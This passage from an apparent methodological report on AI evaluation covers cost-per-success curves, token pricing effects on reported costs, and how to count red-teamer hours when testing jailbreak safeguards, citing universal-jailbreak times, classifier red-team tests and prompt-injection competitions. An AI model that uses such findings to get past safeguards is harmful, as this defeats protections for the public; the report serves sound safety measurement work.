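An evaluator who spends $10,000 on a few dozen or more runs that all fail can therefore say that a success probably costs at least $3,300 with that agent and that cap. This is why Irregular wants evaluators to report what they spent on unsolved tasks. The bound doesn't apply to attackers with a better scaffold or to runs allowed to continue longer.

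### Why cost per success falls and then rises

The expected cost per success depends on when the evaluator stops unsuccessful runs. With a very low cap, hardly any runs have time to succeed, so the cost per success is high. Raising the cap at first lowers this cost because more runs can finish. Eventually, most of the remaining runs are stuck on an early mistake or a problem the model cannot solve, so raising the cap further mainly increases the money spent on failed runs.

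AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success at different caps on some of their difficult challenges, AISI in tokens and Irregular in turns. As both had expected, the cost per success fell and then rose as the cap increased. The following invented example shows how this happens. An evaluator runs one task 100 times, and each run continues until it succeeds or reaches the cap.

| Cap per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
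|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 | |
| $3 | 6 | $293 | $49 | $39 |
| $10 | 30 | $855 | $28.50 | $23 |
| $30 | 36 | $2,195 | $61 | $223 |

The cost per success falls while each extra success costs less than the current average, and rises once it costs more. Going from $10 to $30 adds six successes at $223 each, which more than doubles the average cost.

Results for DeepSeek v4 Flash in *Beyond Success Rate* show the rising part of such a curve. On Cybench, raising the cap from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the model's success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%, but the cost per success rose by about 40%. Each extra success cost about four and a half times as much as the average success under the lower cap.

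An attacker can choose when to abandon a run, so the lowest point on the curve is a better estimate of the attacker's cost than the cost at the evaluator's cap. On Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, while failed runs cost about $42. If there was only one success in 24 runs, a cap just above $7.15 would have reduced the expected cost from $965 to around $172. However, an evaluator who picks the best cap after seeing the results is likely to underestimate the cost, especially with so few successes. It is safer to choose the cap using one set of runs and calculate the cost from another.

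AISI suggests that finding the lowest point can help evaluators estimate capability without overspending. But the cap at that point may be too low to show everything the agent can do. In the invented example, stopping at $10 would miss a sixth of the successes. A cap chosen this way could also miss the tasks that agents in AISI's tests solved only with more than 10 million tokens.

A large token cap is expensive mostly because of the number of tasks and repeats. AISI reported an average cost of about $10 per run with a cap of 50 million tokens, so running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000.

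### How a price change bends the curve

If every price falls by the same proportion, the curve shifts left on a logarithmic cost axis but keeps its shape. In June 2025, OpenAI cut o3's input and output prices by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025). If the price of cached input fell equally, the cut shifted o3's curve left by a factor of five, or 0.7 on a base-10 logarithmic axis.

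When only one price changes, the curve can change shape because the mix of tokens varies during a run. In the invented 100-step run, output makes up a larger share of the cost in the first half than over the whole run, and cached input makes up a smaller share.

| Price list | First 50 steps | All 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original prices | $2.41 | $7.31 |
| Output at half price | $2.10 (−13%) | $6.68 (−9%) |
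| Cached input at half price | $1.77 (−26%) | $4.78 (−35%) |
| Everything at half price | $1.20 (−50%) | $3.65 (−50%) |

Suppose the agent's score rises by 6 points between steps 50 and 100. At the original prices, this is a slope of 12.4 points per tenfold increase in cost. Halving the output price lowers the slope to 11.9, and halving the cached price raises it to 13.9. The agent did the same work in each case, so an evaluator who compared slopes based on different prices could mistake a cheaper cache for an improvement in the agent.

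Price changes can also reverse which of two tasks costs more. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (Wang, 2026) proves this for token complexity, the lowest expected token cost at which any strategy reaches a given quality on a task. If each token sent to the model has price $\alpha$ and each token it returns has price $\beta$, there are pairs of tasks whose order by cost reverses when the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ crosses some threshold $K$.

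The proof takes one task that needs more input and another that needs more output. If the best strategies use $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ input tokens and $R_1$ and $R_2$ output tokens, the difference in cost is

$$\alpha(Q_1 - Q_2) + \beta(R_1 - R_2).$$

With $Q_1 > Q_2$ and $R_2 > R_1$, the difference is zero when

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} = K = \frac{R_2 - R_1}{Q_1 - Q_2}.$$

Below this ratio, input is cheap enough for the input-heavy task to cost less. Above it, the output-heavy task costs less. (The theorem as printed has these two cases the wrong way round, but the proof gives the right order.)

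Suppose one task uses 1 million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, while another uses 200,000 and 50,000. The two tasks cost the same when the ratio of input price to output price is 0.05. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the ratio is 0.2, and the first task costs $5.25 while the second costs $2.25. If all the input came from the cache at $0.50 per million, the ratio would be 0.02, and the first task would become the cheaper one, at $0.75 versus $1.35.

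The proof assumes that the best strategies stay the same when prices change. That is enough to show that reversals can happen, but in practice a developer might respond to cheaper input by giving the model more to read. For a recorded run, the token counts are fixed, so the algebra applies exactly. By the same reasoning, the ranking of two models on one task can also depend on prices.

### The changing cost of o3

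The published costs of OpenAI's o3 runs changed although the runs did not. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports tests of a preview version on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of grid puzzles. On 100 private tasks, the model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task, using 33.5 million tokens in total, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per task, using 5.7 billion.

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so the foundation estimated the costs. In December 2024, Willison (2024) noted a cost of $6,677 for the smaller setting on 400 public tasks, which implies about $60 per million tokens. On 24 March 2025, the foundation switched to the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think*, reported that the estimate for the larger setting rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2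 brings new challenges for reasoning models* put the smaller setting at around $200 per task. On 10 December 2025, the foundation changed the price again, to $80 per million tokens, based on o3-pro.

The cost per private task can be recalculated for each date from the token counts.

| Date of the price | Price per million tokens | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
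| March 2025 | About $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The estimates rose tenfold and then fell by almost 90%, while the scores and token counts stayed the same. The foundation had paid people about $5 per task, so o3's smaller setting went from about four times the human cost to 40 times, then down to about five. Because the foundation applied a single price to all tokens, the larger setting always cost about 170 times as much as the smaller one.

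The choice of price could also determine whether a result qualified for the leaderboard, which had a limit of $10,000. The smaller setting's run on the private tasks cost less than $3,000 at either of the other prices, but would have cost about $20,000 at the March 2025 price. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also has a $10,000 limit, and some of its cost estimates still rely on the prices of other models.

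One row of the o3 table appears to have been left out of the last update. The table lists $66,772 for the smaller setting's public run, which used 111 million tokens. That cost matches the March 2025 price. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost $8,880. Readers can find the mistake only because the foundation published the token counts.

OpenAI confirmed that the o3 model it later released was a different version from the tested preview, so the released model's costs don't establish what the preview cost. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* gives costs of $1.22 and $2.52 per task for the released model at its low and medium settings, but those are for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, the released model scored 41% at low and 53% at medium, much lower than the preview.

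### Constant-price cost

Evaluators can prevent these shifts by recalculating every recorded run at one fixed price list. If $p_c^0$ is the price of token class $c$ on that list, the constant-price cost of the tokens is

$$C^0 = \sum_c p_c^0\,n_c.$$

Prices for tools and machines need to be fixed too. The evaluator can list separate prices for each model, all from the same date, so that an expensive model still costs more than a cheap one. Using the same prices for every model would turn the dollar axis into a weighted token count.

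Suppose an agent solved 40% of tasks for $10 or less in March, and a new version solved 55% for $10 or less in September. If prices fell in between, the gain could come from the new version, the lower prices or both. Recalculating the cost of the September runs at March prices removes the effect of the price cuts.

The date still matters because price changes can change the curve's shape. The first half of the invented run accounts for 33% of its cost at the original prices, and 37% after the price of cached input halves. An evaluator should publish the price list and, if the conclusion depends on a slope, check that conclusion against a second list. A model released after the chosen date has no price on the list, so the evaluator has to use its launch price or that of a similar model, and say so.

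Recalculating costs also moves the caps. Suppose two unsuccessful runs each stopped at $10. Cached input made up about two thirds of the cost of one, as in the invented run, and about a third of the cost of the other, as Smékal found for Kimi K3. If the price of cached input halves, the runs stop at about $6.55 and $8.23. The evaluator knows the success rate for both only up to $6.55. Drawing the new curve to $10 would treat the runs as failures at costs they never reached.

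When somebody is about to spend money, the evaluator should use current prices rather than constant ones. A company choosing an agent will pay this month's prices, and so will an attacker with $1,000. The evaluator should take prices from the channel the buyer would use, include any discounts the buyer can get, and update the curve when prices change.

### What price indices show

The effect of using constant prices depends on how prices have moved. Zhu calculated two price indexes for January 2025 to July 2026. The first follows each model's list price from month to month, and it fell by about 7% a year. The second adjusts for quality by using benchmark scores to estimate what a model of fixed capability would cost. It fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

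The difference comes from new models, which often launch at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpass. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly. Recalculating an old run at the same model's current price would therefore probably change little for most models, although o3, with its 80% price cut, is an exception. Switching to a newer model saves more, but evaluating that model requires new runs.

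The 40% figure is less certain than its interval suggests. The annual fall ranged from about 29% to 59%, depending on how Zhu handled errors in the capability estimates and which benchmarks linked older models to newer ones. The main version of the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

The index is also a poor guide to the cost of agent runs. It weights input and output tokens three to one and leaves out discounts for cached text. The hypothetical 100-step run has about 200 input tokens, nearly all cached, for every output token.

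The cost of a completed task would be more useful to evaluators. To estimate it, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the output tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. The three resulting series differ in whether the quality-adjusted cost rose or fell.

| Series | Estimated annual change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All months together, from April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Seven-month windows, from September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
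| Thirteen-month windows, from March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Every interval includes zero, so the data can't show whether the cost per task rose or fell. Zhu attributes this mainly to the token counts, which the analytics company Artificial Analysis measured only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu applied those counts to all earlier months, so about two thirds of the observations combine an old price with a later token count, and the series can't show changes in how many tokens a model used. The series are also short, with the last covering only March to July 2026. Zhu withdrew a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the study.

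Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate a much faster decline, with the cost of reaching a given level of performance falling about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They followed the cheapest way to reach each level, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's results don't contradict this estimate, but they can't test it either, because the per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest in Emberson and Roodman's study. Zhu concludes that a reliable index of the cost per task would need new token measurements every month.

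## Human red-teamer hours as the axis

When red-teamers test a model's safeguards, the effort axis counts their working hours. Most published figures concern jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past those safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all the forbidden requests in a subject area, so someone who has one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

### What the curve shows

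If testers are looking for many separate flaws, the vertical axis can show the number found so far. If one success would defeat the safeguard, the axis should show the chance that the safeguard has failed by a given hour. A single test can't show that chance directly, because it only shows whether the safeguard failed. With many testers, the evaluator can plot the share who succeeded within a given number of hours each.

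The choice of outcome can determine whether the curve rises at all. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested filters that Anthropic had built around one of its models by asking red-teamers to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No report contained answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so a curve of universal jailbreaks would stay at zero. But one tester got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports, so a curve of the best result so far would climb to 60%.

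### Four ways to count hours

The horizontal axis can use at least four counts:

- Hours worked are the time that one tester spends on the test.
- Calendar time runs from the opening of the test to its close, including the hours when nobody is working.
- Pooled hours are the hours worked by all testers, added together.
- The best single tester's hours are the time put in by the person who got furthest.

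Suppose 20 testers work five hours each during a week, and another works 40. She succeeds in her 30th hour, on day six, by which time the others have worked 90 hours in total. Her success falls at 30 hours on an axis of individual hours, 120 hours on an axis of pooled hours, and six days on a calendar axis.

Calendar time is the least informative of these. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a public contest to make a bank's payment agent send money to a forbidden recipient. The contest ran from March to August 2026, but 97.7% of the attacks came in one week in March. On a calendar axis, the agent would appear to resist attacks for months when hardly anybody was attacking it.

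Hours worked are also hard to measure, because testers think and read between queries. Sharma and colleagues divided the logs into equal intervals, counted those in which each tester sent at least one query, and multiplied that count by the interval length. If a tester sends queries at 10:05, 10:20 and 11:50, 15-minute intervals give 45 minutes of work, while one-hour intervals give two hours. The team chose the interval length whose estimates best matched the hours 69 testers reported in a survey.

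The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues warn that it may be too high because people may overestimate their own hours. The statistical uncertainty was also larger than a simple calculation would suggest. When they checked their method on testers whose reported hours they knew, a nominal 99.9% interval contained the reported total only about 90% of the time.

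*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a test of a later version of the filters, asked participants to report their development time with each submission. This is simpler but may miss time they spent on ideas they never submitted.

### Expert time to a first universal jailbreak

AISI reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first and over seven hours for the second. The table adds two results from 2026.

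| System | Subject | Reported effort | Universal jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Later of the two systems | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not stated | Thousands of hours, several organisations | No |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from OpenAI, which then updated the safeguards. A configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The last row is Anthropic's own account, reported by Quartz (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models more cautiously describes their cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

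These four rows don't form a trend. The subjects and developers differ, and the last row combines the work of several organisations, while each of the others gives the time one team took to first succeed.

Even the difference between the first two systems may partly reflect who built each one, although the UK government described it as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, gives times ranging from about 30 minutes to about five hours for jailbreaking the latest models from different providers. AISI also found that jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse were often much easier to find, even on the same model.

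Chance matters too, because each time may be a single observation. If both systems were equally hard to break and success came at a constant rate, the second time would still be at least 42 times as long as the first in about one case in 43. This is fairly good evidence that the second system was harder, but the 95% interval for the true ratio, again assuming constant rates, runs from about 1 to about 1,600.

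It is also unclear how many people's work an "expert hour" includes. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four AISI experts working together on one chatbot, with automated help. It separately reports that the team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. If four people worked on that test throughout, the total would be about 24 person-hours.

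### Two tests of Anthropic's filters

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to the first test of the filters and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Anthropic's article about the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also reports a public demonstration of a newer version.

| | First test | Public demonstration |
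|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active | 339 |
| Calendar time | Two months | Seven days |
| Pooled hours | About 4,720 | About 3,700 |
| Average hours per person | 26 | 11 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| People who got past every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus a borderline case |
| Prizes and other payments | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The newer filters were not necessarily weaker. The questions were different, and the first version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to use. A filter that refused everything would survive any number of hours of red-teaming, so person-hours mean little without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

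The averages depend on who counts as a participant. The demonstration's count of 339 participants is the same as the number of people who passed the first question, so it may leave out anyone who tried that question and failed. The first test's rule for active participants could exclude a tester so skilled that the filters rarely blocked them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has a similar weakness, because it counts queries only from users whose refusal rate is above 5%.

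Success also needs a careful definition. One report in the first test initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in how the system had been deployed and did not count it. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the filters alone, but a test of the whole system should count it, because an attacker would have benefited from the fault.

### Competitions that count attempts

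Large public competitions often count attempts, which the software can record exactly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models by almost 2,000 people, an average of around 900 each. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) made an agent break a policy.

The same study plots success after 1, 10 and 100 queries. With one query, the models broke policy on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, and with ten, most came close to 100%. The queries come from a set of attacks that people had already developed during the competition, and which also worked on models outside it. The query axis therefore leaves out the time it took to develop the attacks, and a newcomer without them may need more than ten queries.

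Attempts can't easily be converted into hours, because an attempt may be a whole conversation in one study and a single message in another. Anthropic's demonstration had more than 300,000 chat interactions in about 3,700 hours, or roughly 80 an hour. At that rate, 1.8 million attempts would take over 22,000 hours, but this assumes that an attempt takes as long as one of those interactions.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which covers a newer competition with 13 models, distinguishes attempts from submissions. Participants could try an attack many times, look at the responses and submit it for a verdict only when they thought it had worked. If somebody makes 20 attempts, submits four and succeeds once, the success rate is 5% per attempt and 25% per submission. The organisers also hid the models' names so that participants could not choose targets by reputation.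 Otherwise, most of the effort might have gone to models with a reputation for weakness.

### Why one hour is not worth another

The most obvious difference between testers' hours is skill. Sharma and colleagues invited participants ranging from newcomers to people who hunt software flaws full time. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than the seven hours its experts took. The value of an hour also changes during a test, as testers learn how the safeguard reacts and later grow tired. Experts who tested an earlier version start the next test with ideas that have already worked.

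Red-teamer hours look more productive than they were when testers use other people's findings. In AISI's 10-minute test, the expert used a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time somebody else spent finding it. When testers share findings during a test, their pooled hours become more like one long effort, but the testers are no longer independent.

Money affects how many people take part and what they aim for. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day of its demonstration, which may have attracted more or better testers for the remaining days. In the first test, payment depended on getting answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers might have found stronger attacks with more incentive.

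Access can make an hour of red-teaming far more productive. Testers in the first test knew how the safeguards were designed and learned which of their answers had passed. In the demonstration, an automated grader gave quick verdicts, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the information to see whether it worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could have responded to attacks on a real product. Real attackers might need more hours than these testers did.

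Finally, some participants in the first test used other language models to help develop their attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Ten expert hours with such a tool are hardly comparable with ten hours without it.

### What a null result proves

The limit of about $3/n$ on the success rate after $n$ failed runs has a counterpart for hours. Suppose successes arrive at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per person-hour. The chance of seeing none in $H$ hours is

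$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda H}.$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{H} \approx \frac{3}{H}.$$

Red-teaming for 3,000 hours without a success gives a bound of one success per 1,000 hours. The 4,720 hours that Sharma and colleagues estimated give a bound of one per 1,600 hours, and the ends of their interval for the hours give bounds of one per 1,100 and one per 2,500.

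Even the bound of one per 1,000 hours is only modestly reassuring. At that rate, an attacker who works for 100 hours has about a 10% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of ten such attackers succeeds is about 63%.

The calculation assumes that every hour is equally likely to bring a success, whoever works it. Suppose instead that a success takes 100 hours of work by one person, and that 180 people each work 17 hours, for a total of 3,060. Nobody succeeds, because everyone stops 83 hours too early. Yet an attacker who works for 100 hours is certain to succeed, ten times the rate that the bound seemed to allow. Thirty people working 100 hours each would have produced 30 successes in slightly fewer total hours.

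To allow for this, let the success rate $h(u)$ depend on how many hours $u$ the tester has already worked. If tester $i$ stops after $t_i$ hours, the chance that nobody succeeds is

$$P(0) = \exp\left(-\sum_i \int_0^{t_i} h(u)\,du\right).$$

When every $t_i$ is 17, the result depends only on the rate during the first 17 hours. Adding more testers makes the estimate for those hours more precise but gives no information about the hundredth hour.

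Anthropic's demonstration suggests that the rate can rise. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If the 3,700 hours were spread evenly over the week, about 2,640 fell in the first five days. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported an upper bound of one success per 880 hours, but the rate over the last two days was about one per 260 hours. If the rate were constant, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two days would be $(2/7)^4$, or 0.7%. The true chance could be higher, because the prizes may have increased effort late in the week and the four people may not have worked independently.

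A null result is more useful if the report also bounds the share of people who would succeed. If none of 180 testers succeeds, the 95% upper bound for similar people making a similar effort is about 3/180, or 1.7%. This bound doesn't assume a constant success rate per hour, but the testers must still be independent and resemble the attackers.

The second is the number of testers who reached each level of effort. Suppose five of the testers had worked 150 hours each. Together they would have contributed 250 hours beyond their hundredth, and if none of those hours produced a success, the upper bound on the success rate for that stretch would be one per 83 hours. This is much weaker than one per 1,000, but it applies to the persistent attacker the evaluator is worried about. The testers who stopped earlier are like censored runs.

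The same reasoning applies to attempts. The hardest level in *APort Vault* attracted 853 attacks, and nobody won its $5,000 prize. If those attacks were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.35% per attack. But participants made many attacks in a single session, presumably often variations on the same idea, so there were fewer independent attacks and the bound should be higher.

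### Combining human and automated effort

Most red-teaming now involves both people and machines. OpenAI, for example, bases its claim that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor partly on internal and external testing and partly on automated red-teaming. An evaluator who wants one axis can convert machine spending into hours by dividing it by a wage. If people work $H$ hours at a wage of $w$ dollars an hour and the machines cost $D$ dollars, the combined effort is

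$$H^* = H + \frac{D}{w}.$$

There is a good argument for combining human and machine effort on a single cost axis. An attacker with $10,000 can spend it on people, machines or both, and a defender wants to know whether any combination would break the safeguard. A single axis also keeps a team from looking efficient merely because it moved most of its work to machines.

But the conversion depends heavily on the wage. Suppose one team breaks a safeguard with 6 hours of expert work and $600 of computing, and another breaks it with 12 hours and $60.

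| Wage per hour | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 18 hours | 13.2 hours |
| $90 | 12.7 hours | 12.7 hours |
| $200 | 9 hours | 12.3 hours |

The second team used less effort if the hourly wage is below $90, and the first team did if it is higher. The right wage is hard to determine. Anthropic paid out about $20 per estimated hour in its first test and about $15 in its demonstration, but mostly as prizes for the few who did well. Many participants earned nothing and presumably took part out of interest. Neither figure shows what it would cost to hire an expert, and a state employee or a volunteer attacker may not think in terms of wages.

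Measuring machine effort by running time doesn't solve the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a typical run on a simulated company network took about 15 hours and cost $168. The test measured capability, using a model without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks. Measured by running time, the run counts as 15 hours of effort. If its cost is converted to human labor at $20 an hour, it counts as 8.4 person-hours, and at $200 an hour, less than one. With this conversion, the run would also become shorter whenever the model's price fell, although the human hours on the same axis would not change.

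Pricing human hours at a wage also assumes that people and machines are interchangeable, which they often aren't. A team can start a thousand copies of a program in an afternoon but may need months to find ten more experts. And once somebody has built an automated tool, reusing it takes little effort. If the tool took 400 hours to build and finds a jailbreak in one hour, the effort is 401 hours for the first user and one hour for the next.

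It is therefore usually safer to plot person-hours on one graph and machine cost or tokens on another. Each success then has two values, such as 6 hours and $600, and readers can apply whatever wage suits their decision. Evaluators should report the time spent building tools as a third number. They can also add a combined axis, provided they calculate it using at least two wages and show the original numbers alongside it.

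### What to record

A later team can compare its hours with an earlier team's only if the earlier record shows what those hours contained.

| What to record | Why a later team needs it |
|---|---|
| Hours for each tester, and how the evaluator measured them | A total hides whether anybody worked long enough to succeed |
| The tester's own hours, the pooled hours and the date at each success | The same success has a different position on each axis |
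| Testers' experience, including with earlier versions | Hours by experts and newcomers are not equal |
| What testers knew at the start and shared during the test | Public or shared findings save time |
| Pay, prizes and the dates of any changes | They affect who takes part and for how long |
| The model, the safeguard settings and the refusal rate on harmless requests | A stricter filter may only be less usable |
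| Feedback to testers, and any fixes or bans during the test | Feedback saves time, while fixes and bans cost it |
| Automated tools, their cost and the hours spent building them | Machine effort may have replaced human effort |
| The exact criterion for success, and all partial successes | A null result depends on what would have counted |

The last row matters because criteria change. Earlier reports on Anthropic's models mentioned universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". Without both definitions, a reader can't tell whether the two null results are equally strong.

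Teams can also compare their hours by attacking the same older system, kept unchanged. If the first team needed a median of six hours to break it and a new team needs three, one hour of the new team's time equals roughly two of the first team's on that kind of task. The new team must not have seen the earlier solutions, and both teams need several independent attempts, since a single pair of times could easily differ twofold by chance.

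## Fitting a trend and deciding whether to stop

Evaluators fit lines to capability curves to compare how fast scores rise and to judge whether longer runs would change the result. Both uses depend on the slope, which changes with the unit of effort.

### How the unit bends a straight line

The earlier conversion from tokens to steps works for any unit of effort. If the score rises by $b$ points per tenfold increase in total tokens, and tokens grow as a power $g$ of another measure of effort, the score rises by $gb$ points per tenfold increase in that measure. While an agent re-reads its whole conversation at every step, $g$ approaches 2, so a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens becomes about 20 points per tenfold increase in steps. Once context compaction keeps the average conversation length steady, $g$ is 1 and the slope is 10 on both axes.

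One run can go through both phases. Suppose the agent in the invented 100-step run continues to step 1,000, and a summary after every 100 steps cuts the conversation back to its original 4,000 tokens. Throughout the run, the agent's score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens.

| Stretch | Growth in total tokens | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 10 to 100 | 135,000 to 10.35 million (77 times) | 19 |
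| Steps 100 to 1,000 | 10.35 million to 103.5 million (10 times) | 10 |

The curve is straight on a token axis, but its slope nearly halves at step 100 on a step axis, which could be mistaken for a sign that the agent is starting to run out of useful things to try. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the score instead rose by 20 points in each of these stretches, the curve would be straight on a step axis, but its slope on a token axis would jump from about 11 to 20, and the agent would seem to improve faster late in the run.

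An evaluator can check whether the choice of unit contributes to a bend in the capability curve by plotting tokens against steps on log-log axes. The slope of that plot is $g$. If $g$ changes where the capability curve bends, the unit explains at least part of the bend. Dividing the capability curve's slope on the step axis by $g$ removes that part.

### Start-up costs and mixed tasks

A fixed cost at the start of every run also bends the curve. Suppose the agent spends $2 installing software and reading a large codebase before it can solve anything, and the score then rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in further spending.

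| Spending after set-up | Total spending | Points gained | Slope per tenfold increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 to $1 | $2.10 to $3 | 10 | 65 |
| $1 to $10 | $3 to $12 | 10 | 17 |
| $10 to $100 | $12 to $102 | 10 | 11 |

The returns appear to collapse, although each tenfold increase in useful spending brought the same gain. If $F$ is the fixed cost and $E$ the total, the slope at $E$ is

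$$b\,\frac{E}{E - F}.$$

When the total effort is ten times the fixed set-up effort, the slope is only 11% too high. An evaluator can therefore fit a trend to only the part of the curve beyond that point, or plot the effort after set-up and report the set-up effort separately. A buyer still has to pay for the set-up, so any graph used for a spending decision should show the total.

These conversions are valid only if the two units have the same relationship in every run. In a benchmark with varied tasks, the price per token can differ between runs because it depends on what share of the tokens are output and what share come from the cache. The four invented tasks below show the effect.

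| Task | Tokens at success | Cost per million tokens | Cost at success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| B | 2 million | $0.75 | $1.50 |
| C | 4 million | $1.50 | $6.00 |
| D | 8 million | $0.60 | $4.80 |

On a token axis, the agent solves one more task with each doubling. On a dollar axis, the successes come in the order B, A, D, C, and the curve is flat from $2 to $4.80. A cap of 5 million tokens would leave out task D, while a cap of $5 would leave out task C. No single value of $g$ turns one curve into the other, so the evaluator has to recompute the position of every success from the logs.

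### When a curve counts as flat

To decide whether a curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap, $y(C)$, with the score at half the cap:

$$r = \frac{y(C) - y(C/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If $r$ is below 1, they describe the curve as having weak remaining growth. They present this cutoff as a descriptive convention, and it has no special statistical meaning.

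Raw gains can give a misleading impression, which the rule corrects. TerminalBench scores rose only 1.3 points beyond the benchmark's usual budget, compared with 11.7 on FrontierMath. But the TerminalBench gain came between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens, which is about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic axis. Its rate was therefore roughly 9 points per tenfold increase, not far below FrontierMath's rate. SWE-Bench Pro scores rose 0.3 points between 16 million and 30 million tokens, or about 1 point per tenfold increase.

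All six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten models on AISI's short cyber tasks. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI's long simulated attack on a company network, two of five models levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably did so because it couldn't get further, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, probably because it had already completed most of the exercise.

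A threshold of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget allows a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling, so one or two runs can decide whether a curve counts as a plateau. Each SWE-Bench Pro curve is based on 500 runs (100 tasks, five runs each). One success in the second half of the budget gives a rate of 0.7, below the threshold, and a second raises it to 1.3. This may explain why the SWE-Bench Pro results look irregular. Claude Opus 4.5 was above the threshold only when agents received no feedback on their answers, and Opus 4.6 only when they received it. Each FrontierMath curve is based on 60 runs, so a single late success gives a rate of 5.5, and a curve counts as a plateau only if there were none.

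Evaluators should therefore give an interval for the rate. An ordinary regression on a cumulative curve would make the interval too narrow, because each point includes all the successes before it. A safer method is to resample whole tasks with their runs, redraw the curve each time and see how much the rate varies.

The threshold also applies only to the unit it was set in. A slope of 0.7 on a token axis counts as a plateau. The table converts that slope to other units using the invented run.

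| Axis | Slope per tenfold increase | Plateau under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 0.7 | Yes |
| Steps, with the whole conversation re-read | 1.4 | No |
| Steps, with regular compaction | 0.7 | Yes |
| Dollars, between steps 50 and 100 | 0.85 | Yes |

An evaluator who applies the rule to a step axis should also change the threshold to 2 points while the agent re-reads everything. When $g$ is 2, half the steps correspond to a quarter of the tokens, so a test from half the steps to the cap includes an earlier and usually steeper part of the curve than a test from half the tokens.

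### Stopping in tokens and plotting in dollars

Runs that stop at the same number of tokens can differ in cost. Suppose an evaluator caps every run at 10 million tokens, and the runs that hit the cap cost between $3 and $12. For any budget up to $3, the evaluator knows whether each run succeeded within it. Above $3, the cap had already stopped some runs that might have succeeded if they had continued. The dollar curve is therefore complete only up to $3, even though some runs succeeded at higher costs.

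This is likely to happen in real evaluations. For example, if AISI's runs with a cap of 50 million tokens were plotted against dollars, the curve would be complete only up to the cost of the cheapest run that hit the cap.

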